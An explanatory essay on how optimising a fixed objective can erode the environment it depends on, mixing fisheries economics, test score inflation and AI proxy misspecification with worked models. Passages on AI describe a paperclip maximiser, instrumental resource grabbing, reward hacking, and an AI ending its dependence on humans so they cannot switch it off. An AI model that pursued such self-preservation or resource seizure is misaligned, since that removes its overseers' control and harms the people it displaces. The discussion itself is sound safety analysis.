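# Whether optimising a fixed objective can erode the environment its value depends on

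## What it means for an objective's value to depend on its environment

Suppose the owners of a fishing company tell its managers to land as many tonnes of fish as they can. The managers buy better sonar, hire better skippers and land more each year, until too few fish remain to replace those caught and the catch collapses. The managers followed the same instruction diligently throughout, yet over twenty years the company may land less than a rival that tried less hard. Cases like this raise the question of when an agent that efficiently pursues a fixed measure uses up the environment that gave the measure its value, and who bears the loss. The question comes up in natural resource management, education policy and AI safety, where researchers worry about machines that maximise whatever number their designers gave them.

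A *fixed objective* is a measure, such as tonnes of fish landed, that an agent tries to maximise and that stays the same while the agent acts. An *optimiser* is any agent or process, such as a company, a school system or a trained program, that chooses actions by how much they raise a given measure. The *principal* is the person or group the agent acts for. Principals can seldom write down everything they care about, so they usually give the agent a *proxy*, a measure to maximise instead. The *external environment* is everything outside the agent that its actions can change, including natural stocks, other people and institutions.

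Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a simple formal model of this arrangement. A designer ranks outcomes by a true reward function, r*, which is too complicated to write out. The agent receives an approximation, r̂, learns how the environment works, and carries out the policy with the highest expected r̂. The designer gets the expected r* of that policy. The agent never consults r*, so any part of r* missing from r̂ does not affect its choice. Other modellers call a function like r* the *true utility*, because it ranks states of the world by everything the principal cares about.

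### Supply, accuracy and worth

An objective can depend on its environment for supply, for accuracy or for worth.

In the simplest case, the environment supplies something the objective requires. A fishery's catch depends on fish, a sawmill's output on trees, and a shop's sales on customers with money. When the supply runs out, the score on the objective falls. Anyone who watches the score will notice, though perhaps too late to do much about it.

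Dependence for accuracy is harder to spot, because the score can keep rising after it has stopped being a good guide to what people wanted. The standard example is school tests. A mathematics test contains a few dozen questions drawn from a much larger syllabus. While teachers teach the whole syllabus, a pupil's marks on those questions are a fair guide to how well the pupil knows the rest. Once teachers work out which skills the test usually covers and drill those, marks can rise without pupils learning more of the rest. To check for this, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, gave pupils in one large American district an unfamiliar test on the same content. The preliminary results showed that pupils knew far less reading and mathematics than their routine scores suggested. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) reports that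 pupils did better on questions about skills that had made up a larger share of earlier state tests, which suggests that teachers were focusing on the predictable parts.

The distortion is modest for American state tests, which remain a useful proxy despite the pressure on them. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* defines test score inflation as gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes ones, and reports a considerable amount of it in several states. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state tests, which states use to hold schools to account, with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a lower-stakes federal test given to a sample of pupils. Between 2009 and 2024, scores improved faster on the state tests, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Yet the two sets of trends correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, so the states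 that gained most on their own tests mostly gained on the federal one too. Teaching to the test is also only one possible cause of the gap. The tests differ in content, and some schools choose which pupils to concentrate on, or cheat.

An objective can depend on its environment for the worth of what it counts. Paperclips, for example, are useful because people have papers to hold together. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The count of paperclips stays accurate, but nobody is left to use them. The legend of King Midas, which Heylighen (2026) retells in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, has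 the same structure. Midas got real gold, but it was worthless to him once he could no longer eat or embrace his family. Bostrom also considered a subtler version, a "false utopia" that looks desirable today but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

People disagree about where the paperclip story came from and what it was meant to teach. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for AI safety research, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first raised the idea on a mailing list. Most readers took it as a warning that humans might give a machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that humans give the machine one goal and training leaves it with a different and quite arbitrary one. The two readings call for different precautions, but the machine behaves the same way in both.

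### Who loses

A loss can be a fall in the agent's own score or a fall in value to the principal, and the second can happen while the score rises. A school that drills for the test improves its results, but the pupils and the public that pays for their education lose out.

Whether everybody loses in the fishing company case depends on exactly what the owners told the managers to maximise. If they told them to land the most fish over fifty years, then emptying the sea in five was a failure by the company's own measure. The managers may have misjudged the stock. Or the fish may have been a *common-pool resource*, a limited supply that several users draw on and from which it is hard to exclude anyone, and other fleets would have taken whatever the company spared. If the owners instead told them to give nearly all the weight to this year's landings, the managers did as they were told. Later catches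 counted for almost nothing on that measure, and the loss falls on whoever wanted fish after the sea was emptied.

A paperclip maximiser's objective does not depend on whether anyone is left to use the paperclips. Write the objective as U = n, where n is the number of paperclips. Suppose one world has a million paperclips and eight billion people, and another has 10³⁰ paperclips and no people. U is 10²⁴ times larger in the empty world. The number of people does not appear in U, so their disappearance can affect U only by changing n, and in this example it increased n. A true utility function would include people's lives and count paperclips only to the extent that somebody could use them, so the empty world would score about zero.

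A more intelligent agent would not come to regret the result either. It would judge any proposed change to its goal by the goal it already has. A machine built to make paperclips would refuse to switch to valuing human life, because it would expect to make fewer paperclips if it did. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised this point as the orthogonality thesis, which states that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is.

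Heylighen doubts that such an agent could exist. He argues that an agent testing every possible consequence against a single utility function would face more possibilities than any computer could search, and that language models avoid this problem by drawing on the many values implicit in human writing. This is a serious objection to the literal paperclip machine but a weaker one to the general pattern, since a fishing company can try to maximise the tonnage it catches without searching every possible future. Heylighen himself expects that forcing a language model to maximise one quantity would push it towards shortcuts that raise the measured output but give users less of what they want.

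### Misspecification, Goodhart effects and resource acquisition

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the objective that designers give an agent and what they wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. Swapping the order of two outcomes therefore makes a proxy misspecified, even though doubling every score would not. Often the objective omits something the designers care about. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may disrupt the rest for even a tiny gain. Amodei and colleagues expected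 such side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world partly reflects what people prefer.

This gets worse as the optimiser becomes more capable. Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained humanoid robot, which just falls over, with a superintelligent one that has an arbitrary reward function and can rearrange the world to suit it. Misspecification can produce dependence for accuracy and dependence for worth, and theorems about incomplete objectives show how harmful the omissions can be. An objective that ranked outcomes exactly as the principal does, in every environment, would have neither dependence. It could still depend on its environment for supply. Even if tonnes of fish are precisely what the owners want, there must be fish to catch.

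A *Goodhart effect*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when optimising a measure weakens its link to a goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a past correlation between the measure and the goal does not establish that the policy with the highest expected measure also has the highest expected value. Optimisation picks out unusual policies, and the old data may contain nothing like them. The same work notes that some measures still track the goal when optimised, depending on the measure, the choices open to the agent and the environment.

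Goodhart effects are easy to confuse with misspecification, and the two often occur together. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses a scorer that rewards long answers without properly checking whether they are correct. That scorer was wrong from the start, under ordinary conditions, and optimisation merely exploits the error. Goodhart effects make an objective depend on its environment for its accuracy. On a broad reading, they also cover the paperclip case, since a large stock of paperclips stops correlating with usefulness once the users are gone. Researchers have distinguished four variants by their causes.

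*Instrumental resource acquisition* is the taking of resources because they help with some other aim. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything, so Bostrom predicted in a 2012 paper that agents with very different final goals would collect them. Even a modest goal may not limit this. An agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recount them, provided that the extra checks sacrificed nothing it valued. Bostrom also noted, though retellings often omit it, that acquisition may not be worthwhile if the agent lacks technology for extracting and using resources with little effort, or if rivals have already claimed them. Where it is worthwhile, it can deplete the agent's own future supply, and it can also take the things people live on and so destroy the value of whatever the agent is making.

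### Time, regrowth and the case for preservation

Much of what happens to a supply also depends on discounting and regrowth. *Discounting* means counting a later reward for less than an earlier one. With a *discount factor* of 0.9 a year, a tonne of fish next year counts as 0.9 of a tonne today, and a tonne in ten years' time as about 0.35. The equivalent *discount rate* is about 11% a year. A patient agent has a discount factor close to 1 and a low discount rate.

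A *renewable stock* is a resource that regrows at a rate depending on how much of it remains. A fish population, for example, grows slowly when few fish are left to breed, and also when it has nearly filled its habitat and food and space run short. Growth is fastest at some size in between, and the largest harvest that it can replace indefinitely is the *maximum sustainable yield*.

Take a stock of 1,000 tonnes, and suppose that if the boats remove 100 tonnes the remaining 900 grow back to 1,000 within the year. The company can land 100 tonnes now and every year after, or all 1,000 tonnes now and nothing again. With a discount factor of δ, the endless series of catches is worth 100/(1 − δ) tonnes today. At a factor of 0.95 that comes to 2,000 tonnes, and the company does better to keep the stock. At 0.8 it comes to 500, and the company does better to strip it. The break-even point is 0.9.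 (The full harvesting model also allows every catch in between and includes the cost of fishing.)

This arithmetic is the core of the opposing view, which holds that a competent optimiser looks after whatever its objective needs. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies it to the paperclip maker itself. His machine gives no weight to human welfare, but it needs zinc, and humans produce zinc. If it seizes everything, it gets a large payoff S once and a small payoff s in every later period, because people who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing. If it takes a moderate share, which Thompson calls taxing, it gets T every period, where T lies between S and s. Taxing wins when

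δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

that is, when the discounted value of the output it would lose is at least as large as the immediate gain from seizing everything. With the fishery's numbers (S = 1,000, T = 100, s = 0) the threshold is again 0.9. Thompson thinks that a superintelligence would probably clear the bar, since software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. It would then behave like a rational autocrat and not like a raider.

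This is a good argument about supply, and it corrects the assumption that an indifferent agent must be destructive. Its weak point is the inference that a long-lived machine will be patient, since a machine could run for centuries and still have an objective that heavily discounts next year. The humans in Thompson's model also lose something to the machine in every period, so the machine preserves only their capacity to produce, at the level that serves its objective.

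A machine also has reason to preserve its environment only as long as it needs it. Thompson assumes that it stays cheaper for the machine to leave zinc production to people than to do it itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how it may be rational for an AI system with a strong goal of self-preservation to end its dependence on humans altogether, so that they can no longer switch it off. Bostrom made a similar point in 2012 about a machine that cooperates because cooperation currently yields more digits of pi. It would stop cooperating at once if circumstances changed so that destroying humanity would yield more.

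An optimiser has this reason to take care of its environment only if it depends on that environment for supply. A school that optimises test results has no such reason to protect the skills the test leaves out, and a paperclip maker that can run its own mines has no such reason to preserve the paperwork that makes paperclips useful. The strength of the reason varies with the agent's discount factor, how quickly the resource regrows, how many rivals the agent has, and how well it understands what it depends on. Mathematical models, experiments with artificial agents, and the records of fisheries, forests and software help to show when the reason is strong enough to make an optimiser protect its environment.

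## Theory: when a well-informed optimiser runs down a resource it needs

The managers of the fishing company in the opening example may have misjudged the stock or competed with other fleets. Neither problem arises if one owner controls a fish population, knows exactly how it grows, and wants only the money from selling fish, this year and in every later year. If this owner still runs the stock down, ignorance and competition cannot be the reason.

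Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, set out the standard economic model of a fishery, which builds on a description of fish growth by the biologist M. B. Schaefer. A year later, Anthony Scott asked what a sole owner would do. Munro and Sumaila (2015) recount in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* that Scott's article had no equations and that the mathematician Colin Clark worked out the formal answer in the 1970s.

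In the Gordon–Schaefer model, a stock of x tonnes grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K).

K is the carrying capacity, the size at which the population stops growing. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the yearly growth rate of a very small population with plenty of room. Growth peaks at rK/4 tonnes a year, when the stock is half of K. With K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.10, the maximum sustainable yield is therefore 25 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500 tonnes.

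### What a single owner does

Suppose that fish cost nothing to catch and sell for one unit of money a tonne. The owner starts with x₀ tonnes and discounts the future at a rate of δ a year. One plan is to sell the stock down to some level x at once and then take only the yearly growth. An endless yearly income of F(x) is worth F(x)/δ today, so the whole plan is worth

(x₀ − x) + F(x)/δ.

Leaving one more tonne in the sea means one unit less money today. It also adds F'(x) to every later year's catch, where F'(x) is the extra growth that an extra tonne produces. At the best stock, x*, the two amounts balance:

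F'(x*) = δ.

For logistic growth F'(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), which gives

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

Under what economists call the golden rule of fisheries management, fish in the sea are an asset like any other. The owner leaves a tonne of fish there only if it earns at least as much as the money from selling it would.

No cleverer plan does better. The catch at any moment equals growth minus the change in the stock, and integrating by parts turns the present value of any plan into

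x₀ + ∫ e^(−δt) [F(x) − δx] dt.

The bracket is the stock's growth minus the interest the owner gives up by not selling it. The same x* maximises the bracket at every moment, so the owner should go straight to x* and stay there.

With a discount rate of 4% and a starting stock of 500 tonnes, the rule gives x* = 500 × (1 − 0.4) = 300. The owner sells 200 tonnes at once and takes 21 tonnes a year from then on, which is worth 200 + 21/0.04 = 725. Keeping all 500 tonnes and taking 25 a year is worth 625. Either stopping at 350 tonnes or going on to 250 would be worth about 719.

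At a 12% discount rate, no positive stock satisfies the rule, because even the last few fish multiply at only 10% a year. The owner does best to sell everything for 500, since taking 25 tonnes a year forever would be worth only about 208.

The owner kept the same objective, forecast correctly and achieved the highest possible score. Yet at a discount rate of 4% the fishery yields 16% less each year than it could, and at 12% it is eventually destroyed. A falling yield therefore doesn't, on its own, show that an optimiser has made a mistake.

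The loss falls on people other than the owner. At the 4% rate, buyers get 200 extra tonnes at the start and 4 fewer in each later year, so after fifty years they have had less fish in total. Munro and Sumaila argue that society might want a larger stock than a private owner does, because society's discount rate is probably lower and because many people value a species simply for existing, which earns the owner nothing.

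### Costs that rise as the fish thin out

Fish are harder to find when there are fewer of them, and this protects the stock. Let p be the price of a tonne and c(x) the cost of catching one when the stock is x. The golden rule becomes

F'(x*) − c'(x*)F(x*)/(p − c(x*)) = δ.

Costs fall as the stock grows, so c' is negative and the second term is a gain. Economists call this gain the marginal stock effect. A tonne of fish left in the sea breeds and also makes the rest cheaper to catch.

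If the price stays at 1 and a tonne costs 200/x to catch, where x is the stock, the cost per tonne is 0.40 at a stock of 500. At a stock of 200 the cost equals the price, so fishing is no longer profitable.

| Owner's discount rate | Stock kept if catching is free (yearly catch) | Stock kept if a tonne costs 200/x (yearly catch) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 500 (25) | 600 (24) |
| 4% | 300 (21) | 483 (25) |
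| 12% | 0 (0) | 346 (23) |
| No weight on the future | 0 (0) | 200 (16) |

The very patient owner now keeps a larger stock than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, because a slightly smaller catch from water dense with fish is more profitable. The owner with a 12% discount rate, who previously wiped out the stock, now keeps 346 tonnes. No discount rate pushes the stock below 200 tonnes.

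James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded in 1962 that a private owner would never take a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the discount rate. Clark showed that this was wrong. In the example above, it fails at any rate over about 3.3%. He went further in two papers of 1973, which gave conditions for a rational owner to exterminate the stock. In Munro and Sumaila's statement of the result, extinction is optimal if

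p > c(0) and δ > 2r.

The first part requires that even the last fish sells for more than it costs to catch. The factor of two in the second part allows for the marginal stock effect. Suppose the profit per tonne rises with the stock, steeply at first and then more gently. An owner who sells off a whole stock of x tonnes then earns, on average, at least half the profit per tonne available at x. An owner who keeps the stock at x can harvest at most rx tonnes a year at that full profit, so a year's income is at most 2r times the proceeds of selling everything. If those proceeds earn interest at a rate δ greater than 2r, selling earns more at every stock size. Where costs do not depend on the stock, δ > r is enough.

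Clark's example was the blue whale, which Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* models with a maximum reproductive potential of about 10% a year. In the year-by-year version of Clark's model, that makes extinction optimal at discount rates above 21%, since 1.1² = 1.21. Few firms use a rate that high, but for a species that grows by at most 3% a year, the threshold would be about 6%, which is an ordinary discount rate. Struben objects that people cite this theoretical result as though it described real owners, whose perceptions change and who are not purely rational.

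Much therefore depends on the cost of catching the last fish. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, criticised an influential model by Vernon Smith in which slow-growing species were natural candidates for optimal extinction. Smith had assumed that doubling both the fishermen and the fish would double the catch. Sinn pointed out that the ocean stays the same size, so doubling the fish also packs them more densely and each fisherman catches more. When fish become rare, each catches almost nothing. With that correction, costs rise without limit as the stock shrinks, and the owner never catches the whole stock. But Sinn accepted an exception for species that gather in shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, because a boat may fill its nets as easily from the last shoal as from the first.

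The argument revived in 2007, when Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn argued in the journal *Science* that owners would in practice keep stocks above the level of maximum sustainable yield. University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) lists the four populations they analysed, two of them Pacific tunas and the others an Australian prawn and the orange roughy. Clark and his colleagues disputed the conclusion, and the exchange produced a neat test. Write the catch as

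h = qE^α x^β,

where E is fishing effort, q is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly the catch responds to effort and to the stock. If α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never optimal. If it is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. The reason is again the cost of rarity. Consider an owner who takes the same fraction of the stock each year. When α + β exceeds 1, the cost per tonne climbs without limit as the stock shrinks, and when it equals 1, the cost per tonne stays the same. For one of the disputed fisheries, Grafton and colleagues' own estimates added up to exactly 1.

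Clark's early papers also held prices constant, which critics have called a serious flaw. If the price rises by g a year, the owner gains by waiting, and δ − g replaces δ in the costless rule. With δ at 12% and prices rising 5% a year, the owner in the first example would keep 150 tonnes rather than none. But rising prices can also make it profitable to catch the last fish, so that high costs no longer protect the stock.

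### Thresholds and bad years

Under logistic growth, even a tiny stock can recover. But many real populations have a minimum viable size, below which they die out even without further fishing. *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (Vrizzi and O'Neill, 2025) uses a version of logistic growth in which regrowth stops below a tipping point.

If that tipping point is at 350 tonnes in the costless example, the owner with a 4% discount rate can no longer hold the stock at 300. The best plan is then to stop at 350, which is worth about 719. Knowing the threshold leads this owner to keep more fish, but the stock is left exactly at the tipping point. An owner who starts with 340 tonnes should sell them all immediately at any positive discount rate, because the stock will never grow. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*,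 also found in a more general model that if the minimum viable stock is above zero and the starting stock is small enough, extinction is the most profitable course whatever the discount rate.

A large starting stock can make it optimal to preserve a species. When each extra tonne caught in a year brings less benefit than the last, a huge immediate catch is less worthwhile. Cropper and colleagues (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, showed that in this case, when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small.

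Thresholds also weaken the protection that high fishing costs give a species. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, concluded that when anyone may fish, extinction depends only on whether the minimum viable population is larger than the smallest population worth exploiting. In the costly example, fishing is profitable until the stock falls to 200 tonnes. If the species needs 150 tonnes to survive, the boats stop in time, but if it needs 250, fishing is still profitable when the population becomes too low to recover. Berck allows one exception, in which the fleet stops temporarily while enough fish remain.

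A fixed catch is dangerous even without a threshold. A yearly catch of 21 tonnes matches the growth of a stock of either 700 or 300 tonnes. If the larger stock slips to 690, growth rises to 21.4 and the stock recovers. If the smaller one slips to 290, growth falls to 20.6, and the same catch drives the stock down faster each year. Pollock similarly warns in *Fisheries* that always taking the maximum sustainable yield is very dangerous, because one poor breeding season could start a slide to extinction.

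A competent owner avoids this by adjusting the catch. The best plan is to stop all fishing whenever the stock falls below x* and wait until it recovers. *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) examines what happens when the owner cannot resell the boats. Before buying them, the owner counts their price as a cost of fishing, but afterwards only running costs matter, so it pays to fish down to a smaller stock. If the boats never wear out, the stock can stay at that lower level permanently. But if the existing boats are too few to hold a depleted stock down, and new ones would not earn back their price, the stock settles at a higher level.

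The risk of losing the stock can lead an owner to keep either fewer fish or more. Suppose there is an 8% chance each year that disease will wipe out the fish, however many there are. The owner should add that 8% to the discount rate, since later catches may never come. A patient owner with a discount rate of 4% then behaves like one with a rate of 12% and strips the stock. But if a small stock is more likely to collapse than a large one, the risk is a reason to keep more fish.

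### The value of waiting

Extinction is permanent, but an owner who keeps the fish can still sell them later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping this choice open has a value of its own when the owner expects to learn something. Economists call this option value, or more precisely quasi-option value.

Take the owner with a 12% discount rate who is about to sell 500 tonnes. By next year, researchers will know whether the living population can supply a medicine. There is a one in five chance that it can, which would make the stock worth 1,500 to the owner. Without that news, selling now for 500 is the best choice. Keeping the fish permanently has an expected value of about 439, and selling them next year whatever happens is worth about 469, counting one year's catch in both cases. But an owner who waits for the news can keep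 the fish if the medicine works and sell them if it doesn't. That plan is worth

(25 + 0.2 × 1,500 + 0.8 × 500)/1.12 ≈ 647.

The opportunity to learn before deciding adds 178 and reverses the decision.

Option value gives an optimiser a selfish reason to be cautious. It can be large when the choice is irreversible and useful information is coming. It disappears if the owner expects to learn nothing. It also includes only benefits that are part of the owner's objective, so this owner would sell the fish today if the profits from the medicine would all go to a drug company.

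### A final date, and things that can replace the stock

An owner whose lease runs out on a known date has no use for fish after that date. In the costless model, the owner at 4% still keeps 300 tonnes until the last day of the lease, then catches it all. With a limited fleet, the owner has to start stripping the stock earlier. With costs of 200/x, the owner stops at 200 tonnes because the rest isn't worth catching. But if the next leaseholder pays a fair price for the remaining stock, the first has as much reason to preserve it as a permanent owner would.

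Whether depletion is a loss also depends on what the owner does with the money. Both owners end up with a higher income if they bank the proceeds. The owner at 4% sells 200 tonnes in the first year. If a bank pays 4%, the proceeds earn 8 a year, which with the 21 from fishing makes 29 a year for ever, compared with 25 from the full stock. At 12%, the owner who sold everything earns 60 a year and has no fish.

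Robert Solow and John Hartwick developed this idea in the 1970s for whole economies that use exhaustible resources such as oil. Hartwick's rule is that a society should invest all its profits from running down a resource in capital such as machines and buildings. Under suitable conditions, people can then keep consuming the same amount indefinitely. Sinn (1981) summarises the conditions that Solow and Joseph Stiglitz found. Constant consumption is possible if producers can readily substitute capital for the resource (an elasticity of substitution above one), or if technical progress keeps raising the output from each unit of the resource. In the common Cobb–Douglas model of production, it is also possible if a 1% increase in capital raises output more than a 1% increase in resource use does.

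This is the strongest defence of running a stock down, but it depends on why the owner discounts the future. A 4% rate that reflects what the money can earn elsewhere points to a real gain. If the owner is impatient and spends the proceeds, nothing replaces the lost stock. The defence also works better for one fishery than for all of them. A single owner can sell and invest elsewhere, but the bank's interest comes from other productive assets, some of which may depend on the sea.

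Money cannot replace everything, either. Dasgupta and Levin (2023) agree that ecosystems are assets, but point out that damage to them is often irreversible, unlike the wear on a road or a machine. Supporters of "strong sustainability", which Vrizzi and O'Neill discuss, argue that a gain on one indicator should not make up for a loss on another. The owner's model cannot settle this disagreement because it measures everything in money from the start.

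### When many people share the stock

Gordon's own concern was a fishery that belongs to nobody. Clark (2013), in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, gives the argument in a few lines. Boats with total effort E catch qxE tonnes, where q measures how easy the fish are to catch. If a unit of effort costs c, the fleet's profit is (pqx − c)E. Whenever that is positive more boats join in, and they keep coming until the stock has fallen to

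x = c/(pq).

At this point, the bionomic equilibrium, nobody makes a profit. In the costly example, the stock is then 200 tonnes, the same level a sole owner with no concern for the future would leave, as Scott had predicted. The yearly catch is 16 tonnes, whereas a sole owner with a 4% discount rate would have caught 25 tonnes a year from a stock of 483 tonnes.

Clark calls this kind of economics "upside down" because a higher price normally encourages more production. Here, if the price doubles, the equilibrium stock drops from 200 tonnes to 100 and the yearly catch drops from 16 to 9. Better boats have the same effect. Each fisherman may understand this and still gain nothing by holding back, because others will take the fish.

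*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the problem famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Hardin concluded that shared resources would be ruined unless people agreed to coerce one another. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay conceptually flawed and prefers earlier work on property rights by Gordon, Scott and others. On their account, the problem is a lack of property rights over the resource, so the remedy need not be central control.

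Johnston (2005) argues in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* that even open access, with no rules at all, does not generally lead to extinction. In the costly example, it leaves 200 tonnes in the water. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made a deeper objection to Hardin's argument, which holds for a resource that anybody can use. She showed that a shared resource need not be open to all. Many of the shared pastures, forests and fisheries she studied had known members and rules, and some had lasted for generations. The users watched one another, punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily, and worked within larger systems of government.

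Neither outcome is universal. Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, sort resource-rich countries into "Hardin, Ostrom, and Clark economies" by how well they can enforce property rights as world prices vary. Hardin economies have many short-lived users, a slow-growing resource and a government with little power to punish offenders.

Game theory covers the case between a sole owner and a fishery open to everyone, where a few users each know that the others are also planning ahead. David Levhari and Leonard Mirman analysed such a fishery in 1980. In their model, next year's stock equals the stock left after fishing, raised to a fixed power, and each user's benefit rises with the logarithm of its catch. If the stock is measured as a share of its natural maximum, the power is one half and the discount factor is 0.95, a sole owner leaves 47.5% of the fish each year,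 two rivals together leave 31%, and ten leave 8%. Compared with sole ownership, the total long-run yearly catch is about 14% lower with two users and about 70% lower with ten.

All of these users are patient and none makes a mistake. Each takes too much because the others will harvest part of whatever it leaves. The model's assumptions guarantee that the stock never quite disappears, since a tiny stock regrows extremely fast and a year without fish counts as infinitely bad.

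Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1993 that rivalry does not always have such clear effects. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) summarise this result as showing that users who act separately can all end up worse off than necessary without depleting the resource. A user can have a selfish reason for restraint when a smaller stock would provoke everyone else into fishing harder. Gerhard Sorger later found that users deplete the resource if they are impatient enough. For experiments with AI agents, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated a benchmark in which four self-interested users of an energy reserve sustain it at a discount factor of 0.95 and deplete it only at lower ones.

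### When self-interest is enough

If a fishery has one secure owner and catching fish costs nothing, some of the stock survives as long as δ is below r. Here, any yearly risk of losing the fishery adds to δ, and any expected rise in price subtracts from it. But the owner keeps enough stock for the maximum sustainable yield only if δ is close to zero.

Several users need more patience. Suppose that N of them share the yearly growth equally and that any one could break the agreement and grab the whole stock before the others reacted. Honouring the agreement is worth F(x)/(Nδ) to each, and cheating is worth x. For logistic growth, honesty pays only if

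Nδ ≤ r(1 − x/K).

With five users and r at 10%, the discount rate has to be below 2% for the agreement to survive. Ostrom's monitors help by limiting what a cheat can take. If five users hold the stock at 300 tonnes and discount at 4%, each user's share is worth 105 tonnes, so the agreement survives as long as nobody can take more than that by cheating.

High costs can save a stock from impatient or numerous owners. This works only if fishing becomes unprofitable while the population is still large enough to recover, and if rising prices or better boats do not lower that point too far. Such protection is easy to assume but may not exist. *Saving the Whales* (2004) examined the bowhead whales of the eastern Arctic, which whalers hunted to extinction. It found that policies aimed only at profit could have preserved the whales under the usual assumptions of fisheries models, but that under assumptions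 closer to the historical facts, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved them.

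## Theory: objectives that leave out parts of the environment

The fishery's owner wanted money and maximised it, so any loss fell on other people. A principal who relies on a proxy can also lose, because the proxy may leave out things the principal cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) asked when such an omission is bound to do harm.

### A model with limited resources

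Their model describes the world with L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute measures something the principal values, so true utility, U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The agent maximises a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of them.

Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses more of them. A state of the world, s, is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The agent changes the world gradually, moving only through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest score of any feasible state.

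Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose one omitted attribute is still above its bound. The agent can reduce it slightly, which frees some resources without changing the proxy score. It can then raise the score by spending those resources on an attribute the proxy includes. The score was therefore not yet at its highest, so the state was not final.

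Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content on a social media site. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

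Suppose revenue and quality each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system improves the site by every standard as it optimises the proxy. Once all four attributes reach 5, any further gain in the proxy lowers true utility. The last step in the table raises the proxy score by about 0.14 and lowers true utility by nearly 1.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the proxy included.

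### When the harm has no limit

Driving an attribute to its lower bound may be harmless. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, whose sum cannot exceed 5. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither attribute can go below zero, an agent maximising the proxy ends with x = 0 and y = 5. Theorem 1 predicts this outcome, which is also the best feasible state because each unit of y adds twice as much true utility as a unit of x.

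Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If you keep changing the world in one direction, you therefore eventually either run out of resources or get a result worse than u.

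If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually reduce true utility to any given level u or below, provided that the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this result.

The proof uses the same trade as before. Among all states with a utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. Starting from that state, the agent can reduce an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a utility of at least u. An agent that keeps raising its score must therefore end up with a utility below u.

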